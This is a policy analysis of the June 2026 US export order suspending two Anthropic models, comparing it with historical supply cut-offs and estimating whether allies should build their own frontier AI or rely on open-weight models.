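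Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to play the problem down. But it named the models, so other researchers could repeat the work, while the government's letter gave no technical explanation. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter supporting the company. If Anthropic's results hold, foreigners could get elsewhere most of the hacking ability that the order denied them. This argument applies only to Fable 5, because by Anthropic's own account Mythos 5 was better than other models at finding and exploiting flaws.

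Some observers suspected that the export order stemmed from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export order. Two weeks after the order, the government also placed limits on OpenAI, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation, though those limits came as a request rather than an order.

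Under either explanation, foreign users had done nothing to provoke the cut-off, much like Japan in the soybean embargo of 1973. British users lost the model along with everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Britain's leading AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also belongs to an American company.

### An old power with a much wider reach

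The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports with both civil and military uses. Officials usually restrict an item by publishing a rule, but they can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that a certain export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment, and the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking machines to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains.

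Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter on 16 June. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied the second provision to every foreigner in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

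The order also controlled something new. For models, the Diffusion Rule would have controlled only the export of weights, while the June letter covered the running model. This is lawful only if answering a foreigner's question counts as an export, and the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the power already existed.

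Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether giving foreigners inside the United States access to Fable counts as an export. The law treats a "release" of controlled technology to such a person as an export to that person's home country. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or code. The government could reply that the answers gradually reveal the model, because a rival can train its own model on millions of them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules already let companies give foreigners in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct much of the original code from it. By that standard, distillation does not turn access into a release.

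Rozenshtein offers the government a narrower argument, that some answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools already subject to controls. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning the whole model only if the company's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Members of Congress from both parties had already asked the department to explain its legal authority and its technical evaluation, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Sam Liccardo's office. The department withdrew the order a week after the lawsuit, before any court could rule on it. The order's weak legal basis offers buyers little comfort, because Anthropic obeyed it within hours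 despite thinking it unjustified.

### What it took to lift the order

American organisations regained access first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of entities and their foreign employees, according to wording quoted by Tech Policy Press. Anthropic described the entities as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Its Glasswing partners in other countries had to wait, so for several days access to Mythos 5 did depend on an organisation's country. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

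To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement now interrupts the work of customers everywhere. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises to give the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government testing and assign staff to joint research. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic made these commitments in exchange for the end of the licence requirement.

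No foreign government took part in this bargain. American officials can now study each new Anthropic model before other countries' officials do, unless the company or the U.S. government shares it with them.

### GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to limit an unreleased model. OpenAI agreed and the next day released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI publicly objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners".

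Government experts tested the model, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) calls it the first American frontier model to go on sale after a federal review. The White House rejects that description. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that "no such permission is required or granted", and pointed to an executive order of 2 June in which President Trump ruled out compulsory licensing of new models.

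The law firm Spencer Fane argues that the Anthropic case made the voluntary system compulsory in practice, since companies now know what can happen if they decline a request. That seems right, at least for companies selling frontier models. Still, the restriction on GPT-5.6 treated most Americans and most foreigners alike, since anyone outside the approved group waited the same two weeks.

### The EU waits until September

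The EU had been asking for Mythos since April, and in June Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the agency had Mythos 5. The American order can account for only 18 days of that wait, and negotiations between Anthropic and European officials took up most of the rest.

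Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the newest version. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already given ENISA GPT-5.6-Cyber, and that by September the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra. A second American supplier protects ENISA if it falls out with Anthropic, but hardly at all if a US government order covers both companies. Sweden and Finland got better protection in the 1970s by buying uranium enrichment from the Soviet Union as well as the United States.

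The Commission responded to the new hacking tools on 7 July, a week after the order ended. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes an action plan that consists mostly of recommendations and relies on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos.

### Statements and money

European governments had responded much sooner. On 15 June the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), which treats the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal and proposes more European autonomy. Two days later, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, France and Germany issued a joint statement of their "shared vision" for European technology. They argued that Europe had to build its independence now (Davies, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*). Germany's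 interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said his country urgently needed to catch up.

On the same day as the VivaTech statement, President Emmanuel Macron was trying to regain access to the American models. He met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the G7 summit in Evian, where leaders discussed supplying the strongest models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because a French company that needs to find the flaws in its software this summer can't wait for a model that does not exist yet.

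Much of the money for national models dates from before the order.

| Country | Project | Begun |
|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, a private company that publishes many of its models | 2023 |
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing power, with up to C$240 million for the developer Cohere | 2024 |
| India | Free use of 4,096 Nvidia chips for the start-up Sarvam | 2025 |
| South Korea | A state-funded contest between five teams to build a national model | 2025 |
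| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think, an open-weight reasoning model | 2025 |
| Japan | A plan to spend about 1 trillion yen (over $6 billion) in five years on domestic AI | 2025 |

These governments had watched the United States restrict chips since 2022, and several also wanted models that worked well in their own languages. The June order cannot have started projects that were already a year or more old, but it may lead these governments to spend more, as the events of 1974 kept governments paying for European enrichment plants they had already approved.

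Some of the new models also depend on Chinese work. The first K2 Think was adapted from Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. South Korea tried to rule this out, and in January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver from its contest, partly because Naver's entry used a component from Qwen.

Other buyers became more dependent on Anthropic. Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's largest companies, arranged to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. Anthropic also opened an office in Seoul and announced new Korean partnerships. Most companies had no reason to change supplier, because the suspended model was unavailable for less than three weeks and its predecessor kept working.

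### Mistral

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's closest equivalent to Anthropic or OpenAI. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, at a valuation of €11.7 billion (about $14 billion). Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion by June 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). That is more than 60 times Mistral's valuation, and the nine months between the two figures explain only part of the difference.

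Compute limits Mistral more directly. The company trained Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would need more than three months to train LongCat 2.0, which probably took Meituan about one month. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. That is a large increase for Mistral, but about 0.25% of the AI chips Nvidia is likely to make in 2026.

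A bank or ministry can install an open-weight Mistral model on its own machines, and neither Mistral nor the US government can then switch it off. According to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the French bank BNP Paribas widened its partnership with Mistral in the spring to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks, while the EU was still waiting for Mythos. Mistral still needs American chips, so a customer that moves to it from Anthropic would avoid an order like that of 12 June but could still be affected by a ban on chip sales.

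### Changing models is easy

Moving off VMware takes a large company years, but switching from a suspended AI model can take an afternoon, because a program can usually send its requests to a different model after a small change. Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both stayed available throughout the suspension.

A suspension can still catch companies unprepared. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that some software switches automatically to a supplier's newest model, so a company might have been using Fable without knowing it. A bank or hospital may also have to repeat its testing on a replacement before its own rules allow it to switch. Most companies can prepare for these problems by keeping a second model tested and ready.

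The second model gives full protection against Washington only if it is an open-weight one that the user can run. Such models were gaining users well before the order. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, found in a 2025 study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that Chinese open-weight models had risen from about 1% of its traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Its customers are mostly developers who enjoy trying new models and care about price, so the figure is a poor guide to what banks or ministries use. Because Chinese models' share was already rising, a further rise after June 2026 would be weak evidence that the order drove users away.

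Moonshot or Alibaba could stop publishing new models at any time. Users would keep the old ones, but these would become outdated. Governments also worry about flaws or political bias that a Chinese developer might have left in a model, and they cannot easily check for either.

How long a buyer would have to manage without the best models depends on how fast others catch up. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If so, a user who lost Mythos would wait at most a year for an equivalent, five years less than Europe took to get Ariane to the launch pad for its first attempt, though the American companies will have better models by then.

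### Build or use

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued at the G7 for using the best models, wherever they come from. She said the United States and the EU had "complementary strengths", with American companies leading in frontier models and Europe becoming a leading market for AI in industry (The National, 2026). Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal AI company Legora, agrees. Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Jarek Kutylowski of DeepL, a German translation company that trains its own models, want Europe to build its own.

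Each executive's view suits his business. Legora buys models and would suffer if it had to use weaker models than its American competitors use. Mistral and DeepL sell models and would gain from public orders. Von der Leyen has to consider both kinds of company, and far more companies buy models than sell them.

Much of the disagreement is about the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and open-weight or other cheap ones. A buyer who loses the best models but can still run the others loses only this gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI is worth €100 billion a year to an economy that uses the best models and €90 billion with open-weight ones, so the premium is €10 billion a year. Suppose also that a home-built frontier model costs €5 billion and has to be replaced every year because it falls behind. With interest at 3%, the country pays €5.15 billion a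 year.

| Cut-off | Loss | Yearly chance above which building pays |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days, premium of €10 billion a year | €0.5 billion | Never pays |
| One year, premium of €10 billion | €10 billion | 52% |
| One year, premium of €30 billion | €30 billion | 17% |

The table assumes that the home-built model is as good as the one it replaces. If it closed only half the gap, building it would never be worth the cost in the second case, and the threshold in the third would double to 34%. A tested open-weight model on European machines is therefore good value as insurance against another suspension like the one in June 2026, while a European frontier model is poor value.

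Supporters of building a European model have two good replies. The first is that a model can earn money in ordinary years. If sales brought in €4 billion a year, the threshold in the second case would fall from 52% to about 12%. Ariane survived this way, by launching other people's satellites. The case for building therefore depends heavily on whether companies outside Europe, or at least the many European ones that now pay Anthropic and OpenAI, would choose the European model without being told to.

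The other reply is that the fallback might disappear. The calculation assumes that someone will keep publishing strong open-weight models, but the strongest now come from China, whose government could ban their release. Without them, the loss in a long cut-off would be much closer to the full €100 billion. This is an argument for paying Mistral or others to keep publishing decent open-weight models, which costs far less than matching Anthropic.

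Under the G7's idea of a trusted partnership, the United States would promise in advance not to cut its partners off, which would make using American models safer. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, such a promise works only if buyers believe it, and convincing them will be hard. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic opened Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries and Trump signed his order against compulsory licensing, but a single letter overrode both ten days later.

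## How the cases compare, and what they predict for tiered access

The table below compares the eight cases. In most of them, several buyers responded, so each row follows only the substitute that best allows a comparison. The last column names buyers who relied on the same supplier but built nothing comparable.

| Case | Trigger | Decision | First service | Public cost | Quality against the original | Who did not build |
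|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment: Urenco and Eurodif | None clear; the American halt of 1974 came later | 1970 and 1972 | 1976 and 1979 | Roughly $3.5 billion for Eurodif's plant (estimate) | Same product, about 60% dearer in 1981 | South Korea, Mexico, Yugoslavia |
| Rockets: Ariane | American conditions on launching Symphonie | 1973 | 1979 | About $550 million, before inflation | Older technology, but 60% of commercial launches by 1996 | Canada; Britain cancelled its own rocket |
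| Satellite navigation: Galileo | No cut-off; fear of a foreign monopoly | 2002 | 2016 | About €10 billion to 2020 | Comparable, and used alongside GPS | Canada, Australia |
| Payments: Russia's NSPK and Mir | Visa and Mastercard dropped some Russian banks, March 2014 | 2014 | 2015 | A little over $100 million of starting capital | Good at home, poor abroad | The Netherlands and Ireland, which gave up national cards |
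| European cloud | None clear | 2012 and 2020 | None at scale | €150 million from France; up to €1.2 billion of aid approved in 2023 | Fewer services; 15% of the European market | Bavaria and most companies |
| AI chips: Huawei's Ascend | American bans on ZTE (2018) and Huawei (2019), which enlarged an older plan | 2014 | 2019 | About $100 billion for the whole chip industry | About a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's current chip | Russia, Western Europe |
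| Chip quotas by country | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | None | None | None | No substitute | Nearly all of the 120 or so countries with quotas |
| Frontier models | Suspension of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Mostly 2023–2025, before the suspension | Open-weight models were already available | Varies; Japan plans over $6 billion in five years | Some months behind | Most companies, including Tata Consultancy Services |

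Russia launched its own payment card about a year and a half after the decision. The two enrichment companies and Ariane took six or seven years, and Galileo took nearly fifteen.

### Five explanations

A cut-off by the supplier is a poor guide to which countries will start building their own technology, but a better guide to which will spend more on what they have started. In uranium, rockets and chips, the plans existed before the supplier's worst conduct, which then brought them money or customers. Galileo is the case a cut-off explains least, because the United States never cut Europe off from GPS and had stopped degrading the civilian signal almost two years before European ministers approved the project. Russia best fits the idea that a real cut-off moves a government more than a threat does, because Putin signed the law on a national card system two months after Visa and Mastercard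 dropped several Russian banks.

Captive demand is the usual explanation for why a substitute survives. Mir would have far fewer users without the laws that moved public employees and pensioners onto it, and Huawei's sales became secure only when Beijing restricted Nvidia's. Ariane fits this explanation poorly. European governments launched too few satellites to keep it going, so it depended on customers such as Intelsat, who could have gone elsewhere. France's computer company CII had public orders for nine years and still disappeared. Captive customers may help most when they are demanding, as Huawei's are.

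How hard a payment network is to replace seems to depend on whether one government can give orders to everyone on it. A bank gains nothing by switching alone, so payment networks should be harder to replace than uranium plants or satellites. This was true of Mir abroad. Inside Russia, however, Mir fits the explanation worst of all the cases, because the state built a working card network in under two years by ordering banks and shops to join. AI chips are a milder exception in the other direction. A laboratory could buy Huawei's chips without waiting for others, but few did in 2019 because their software ran on Nvidia's.

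Building a substitute seems to require existing know-how. Britain and France already had enrichment plants, and Huawei had been designing chips for 15 years before the controls hit it. Russia had no factory that could make modern processors, and it built almost nothing. A buyer can rely on a third country's skills, but the supplier may withdraw them, as TSMC did when it stopped making Huawei's chips, or the equipment may fail, as the imported clocks in India's satellites did. European cloud computing fits the pattern worst. SAP, OVHcloud and thousands of engineers had the skills, but the European share still halved, so know-how is not enough on its own, even if it is necessary.

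The last explanation is that the original improves so quickly that the substitute becomes obsolete. Ariane 6 fits this, since it reached the market as a single-use rocket just when SpaceX had made reuse routine. Huawei's chips are the exception, because they have fallen behind Nvidia's since 2019 but still gained customers. A substitute can fall behind and still sell if the buyer's government keeps the original out, though its users then work more slowly.

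Judging by these cases, countries that already have AI skills and a project of their own are likely to spend more after a cut-off, and the rest are likely to protest and look for another supplier. Those that build a substitute will need customers, willing or captive, and enough money to keep updating it for as long as the original improves.

### What eight cases cannot show

Five yes-or-no explanations can combine in 32 ways, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. Many quite different theories would therefore fit the table equally well.

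There are also too few cases to estimate how often a decision to fund a substitute follows a cut-off. Buyers funded a substitute in seven of the eight cases, but the decision clearly followed a cut-off in only one of those seven, Russia's payment system. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from less than 1% to almost 60%. Even this range assumes the cases were drawn at random, but they are well known partly because something dramatic happened in them.

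The cases aren't independent either. France took part in the substitutes for uranium, rockets, navigation, cloud computing and AI models, so five cases partly reflect the habits of one government. The US government also chooses whom to cut off, most often rivals. China would probably have built its own chips anyway, so attributing its effort to the controls overstates the effect of cut-offs. The dominant supplier is American in every case, and the two cases most relevant to tiered access are both less than two years old.

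### A substitute that already exists

Buyers in the older cases had to wait years for a substitute or find a second supplier with spare capacity, whereas users of AI models can download a substitute. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates how much they give up by doing so. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the day when a closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests.

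On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, level with Fable 5. A company that lost Fable 5 for good on 12 June could have downloaded a higher-scoring Chinese model on 4 November, less than five months later, and an American one with the same score on 1 December.

Most other measurements show a longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer lag is probably closer to what a user would notice.

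The lag is also longer for hacking, the ability that led to the June order. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a similar result using Epoch AI's index.

A test score does not show whether a company can use a model in practice. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey in which developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames missing tools more than weak models. In a comparison of professional work graded by experts, Fable 5 beat the summer's leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, by 92 points on the Elo scale used in chess, meaning graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Mozilla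 promotes open software, which makes its figures favoring closed models easier to believe.

The supply of new open-weight models also depends on decisions in Beijing and Washington. Eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Mozilla also notes that Washington debated banning open weights over the summer and decided against it.

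### Four scenarios

How much a buyer loses with an open-weight model depends on the speed of progress at the frontier and on the frontier premium, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), a paper by Winter-Levy and two colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

When progress is fast and the premium is large, the result is the scenario the Carnegie paper calls Chokepoint World. One or a few companies have systems that others cannot copy, because the laboratories have learned to block distillation and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has both a reason and the ability to restrict the best models. The paper describes the June order as the beginnings of such a regime. Its other three scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

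The older cases suggest a different response to each combination of speed and premium.

| Progress | Frontier premium | Nearest older case | Response that worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large (Chokepoint World) | AI chips | Spend heavily every year, as China does, or bargain for access |
| Fast | Small | None | Use the follower and keep it tested |
| Slow | Large | Satellite navigation | Build, because the substitute stays useful for decades |
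| Slow | Small | Uranium enrichment | Add a second supplier |

AI models are improving quickly in late 2026. On Raschka's index, the leading closed model rose from 323 points in June to 368 in early December. The best open-weight model scored 337, trailing by 31 points, or about two-thirds of the leading model's gain over those six months. For most office work and much programming, that lead looks small. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the best open models of the summer could do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

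The premium is larger for hacking, and may be larger than anyone outside the laboratories can measure, because companies keep some models private. The United States has so far restricted access exactly where the premium is highest. In late 2026, the second row of the table therefore applies to most users, while a few sensitive abilities are moving towards the first.

The two variables also affect each other. Mozilla estimates from public test data that the length of tasks closed models can complete has been doubling every 5.5 months, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. This means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 2.8. So if progress keeps speeding up, open-weight models can become worse substitutes each year even if they stay the same number of months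 behind.

### The price of a frontier developer

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a coalition of allied democracies that wanted to stop using American models altogether would need about $500 billion over four years to build a company that could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, warns that the numbers may be well off but expects the order of magnitude to be right.

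| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million Nvidia chips, in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep voters on side, such as energy subsidies and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying about half of the existing sector, including teams from companies such as Mistral | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Power and grid connections | $13 billion |
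| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

If all goes well, Leicht expects a frontier model about two years after the project launches. The project would still depend heavily on the United States. It would need chips equal to half of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2026, and its programmers would need American AI agents until they had built their own. To counter this dependence, Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold things American chipmakers need, above all ASML's lithography machines.

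The break-even rule can now use a published figure for the cost of building, $500 billion over four years. Chips make up most of that and last about five years. If the whole investment lasts that long and sales cover the running costs, it comes to about $114 billion a year at a 3% discount rate. The table also gives a much cheaper option, a public reserve of 100,000 chips for running open-weight models. It would cost about $6 billion at the price Mistral is paying for its data centre near Paris, plus an assumed $0.5 billion a year for electricity and staff.

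| What the buyers pay for | Yearly cost | Loss it must prevent, if the chance of a cut-off is 10% a year | The same at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer that lasts five years | $114 billion | $1,140 billion | $380 billion |
| Frontier developer that lasts ten years | $61 billion | $610 billion | $200 billion |
| Reserve of 100,000 chips | $1.8 billion | $18 billion | $6 billion |

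Leicht thinks the most likely members at short notice are the EU, Canada and Australia, whose economies together produce roughly $25 trillion a year. If the risk of a cut-off is 10% a year, a single cut-off would have to cost them about 4.5% of a year's output for the developer to pay for itself as insurance. That loss is measured against using open-weight models, not against having no AI.

Published figures for the cost of a delay are far below that. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, calculate that an American data centre of 100 megawatts loses about $550 million in value for each year that it opens late. At that rate, a year's delay to the five or six gigawatts in Leicht's project would cost around $30 billion. That is about a quarter of the developer's yearly cost, so building would not pay even if a cut-off were certain every year. But the estimate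 covers only the owner's loss, not what hospitals, banks and laboratories lose when they cannot use a model. There is no good published figure for those losses, and the whole case for building depends on their being enormous.

In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht expected the cost of building to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. A coalition that waited a year would pay $700 billion instead of $500 billion if it had to build, and nothing if it did not. On those figures, waiting is cheaper on average unless the chance that the project proves necessary is above about 71% (500 divided by 700). This calculation leaves out the extra year without protection and the possibility that Washington stops the chip sales in the meantime. Still, few treasuries would put the odds that high after one 18-day suspension.

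### Do tiers drive buyers away?

People who expect tiered access to backfire argue that close substitutes are available. A writer in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that every unpredictable pause in access gives developers and governments a reason to move to Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the American government undermines its own effort to sell other countries complete American AI systems when it denies them the best models. ORF Middle East (2026) judges that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work.

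DeepSeek's rise to first place on OpenRouter is weak support, because the order probably explains little of it. On 3 August, seven weeks after the order, DeepSeek overtook Google as the company whose models received the most requests there, ending Google's run of 51 weeks. But DeepSeek's requests had grown more than twelvefold in a year.

The opposing view is that most countries have no alternative to the dominant suppliers. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that fast progress will frustrate governments seeking independence, and that the gap between them and the great powers may grow. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* adds that if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, countries outside the United States and China may never catch up. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, therefore advise such countries to compete at using AI in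 their governments and economies.

Leicht also argues that the cheaper course, funding a model that stays a few months behind the frontier, would waste money whether or not Washington restricts access to the best systems. If it does, followers cannot study or distil those systems, so they fall further behind, and a second-best model is of little use anyway. If it doesn't, importing costs less than building.

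This argument is strong on military advantage but weaker on ordinary dependence. Clayton and colleagues calculate that even a small alternative limits what the supplier can demand, so a bank that can run a decent model on its own machines has less to fear from a threat even if it never switches. Leicht concedes that followers reduce American leverage a little and supports encouraging them, though not through one large public project. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes such a project, a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier that several countries would fund to keep the market competitive. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj worries that a price of $500 billion will become an excuse for doing nothing.

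When the two camps talk about buyers leaving, one means switching to open-weight models and the other means building a rival to the best American systems. Buyers are already switching for routine work, and tiered access gives them one more reason to do so. Very few will build a rival, because it would cost too much and go out of date too quickly.

### Rivals, allies and the countries in between

Among rivals denied access, China will probably keep funding its own chips and models whatever the United States does, because it had the skills and the plans before the export controls. It already has the leading open-weight models. Based on Epoch AI's forecasts, it won't match American compute until well after 2030. Doing so will cost more than the roughly $100 billion of public money it had committed by 2024. Rivals without a comparable AI industry, such as Russia, will probably run Chinese open-weight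 models on whatever chips they can smuggle, at little cost and almost immediately.

This prediction would be wrong if a Chinese laboratory took the lead on independent tests before 2030 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. It would also be wrong if the best Chinese models fell more than a year behind and stayed there, since that would mean denying chips had stopped the substitute, not just slowed it.

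**Close allies got access late or with conditions.** The EU's cybersecurity agency did not get Mythos 5 until September. Britain has tested American models more closely than any other ally, but in late September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, saying that Americans should test American systems first. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report drawing on The Telegraph and Politico, Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that Washington had backed down by 11 October.

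Britain got its access back by asking for it, and allies will probably keep doing the same. Japan lost its place in the queue after the 1974 halt in uranium contracts, but it too kept buying. Some allies may try to host the supplier themselves. *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes one such proposal, made within weeks of the order. Hosting the company's computers in Europe would not by itself free the company from American law, as European customers of Microsoft and Amazon have found.

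France is the most likely exception, because it has a company to support and has long paid for independence. Expected spending across the allies is about €30 billion for the EU's gigafactories and single-digit billions for national models. None of this capacity will arrive quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data centre takes 34 months from approval to operation in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States. Construction of the gigafactories had not begun when they published in June.

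The clearest refutation would be a group of allied governments committing more than $100 billion of public money to one frontier developer by the end of 2028. Ariane is a reason not to rule this out. Its supporters failed for years to convince doubtful governments, which then changed their minds because of a few conditions the United States set on launching two satellites.

Most countries in the middle have no frontier developer, no maker of advanced chips and little to bargain with. They will probably keep buying American chips when they can get licences, rent computing power when they can't, and use Chinese open-weight models for tasks those models do well. They can do all of this within months. National computing programmes will continue at about the scale of India's ($1.2 billion) or Brazil's ($4 billion). A few rich countries, such as the UAE, will get better terms by offering investment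 and promising to keep Chinese equipment out.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Washington will let different countries have different versions of the same systems, much as it once gave civilians a less accurate GPS signal. Most middle countries would probably accept a weaker version, since civilians everywhere used the degraded signal for years and only a few governments responded by building their own satellites.

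The November 2026 chip rule can help test these expectations because it restored licence requirements for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries in the middle group, but not for many comparable ones. If tiered access drives buyers to China, Huawei's sales and the use of Chinese models should grow faster in those five countries than in the others. The comparison is imperfect because BIS chose the five for their risk of passing chips on to China, which suggests that they already had closer ties to China. But if Huawei is delivering 100,000 AI chips a year to buyers in the middle group by 2028, the prediction that these countries will stay with American hardware will have failed.

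### What the supplier can offer

The United States has its own reasons to reassure its customers. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who points out that developers earn most of their money from a model in the few months before competitors match it. Ball adds that nobody spends $100 billion on data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. The United States can reassure customers by making binding promises of supply, giving notice before a cut-off, or sharing control.

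American promises have a mixed record. Washington promised uranium buyers equitable access, then offered 45 of them only conditional contracts in 1974. Nixon's 1972 promise to launch other countries' satellites was so loosely worded that the two sides read it differently. The most believable promise was to buy GPS satellites that could not degrade the civilian signal, but it came too late to stop Galileo.

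The nearest equivalent for AI would be to let an allied government hold a working copy of a model on its own secure computers. Any written promise would at least have to be public. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) notes that the administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August and kept it secret. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that foreign governments cannot tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with them. The abandoned chip quotas were harsh, but they were public.

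Giving notice would be easier. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic 90 minutes in June. The department's November chip rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster, so firms that the rule treats as a risk got far longer than customers of a model on general sale. Notice can weaken a restriction when buyers are able to stockpile, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory before the ban of December 2024. Nobody can stockpile answers from a model on someone else's servers, although a rival could use the time to collect them for distillation.

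A month's warning would let a bank test a replacement model before it lost its current one. Washington would still want to act at once against a dangerous flaw, but it could limit the harm by leaving the previous model running, as happened with Opus 4.8 in June, and by writing the order narrowly enough that the company could obey it without shutting out everyone.

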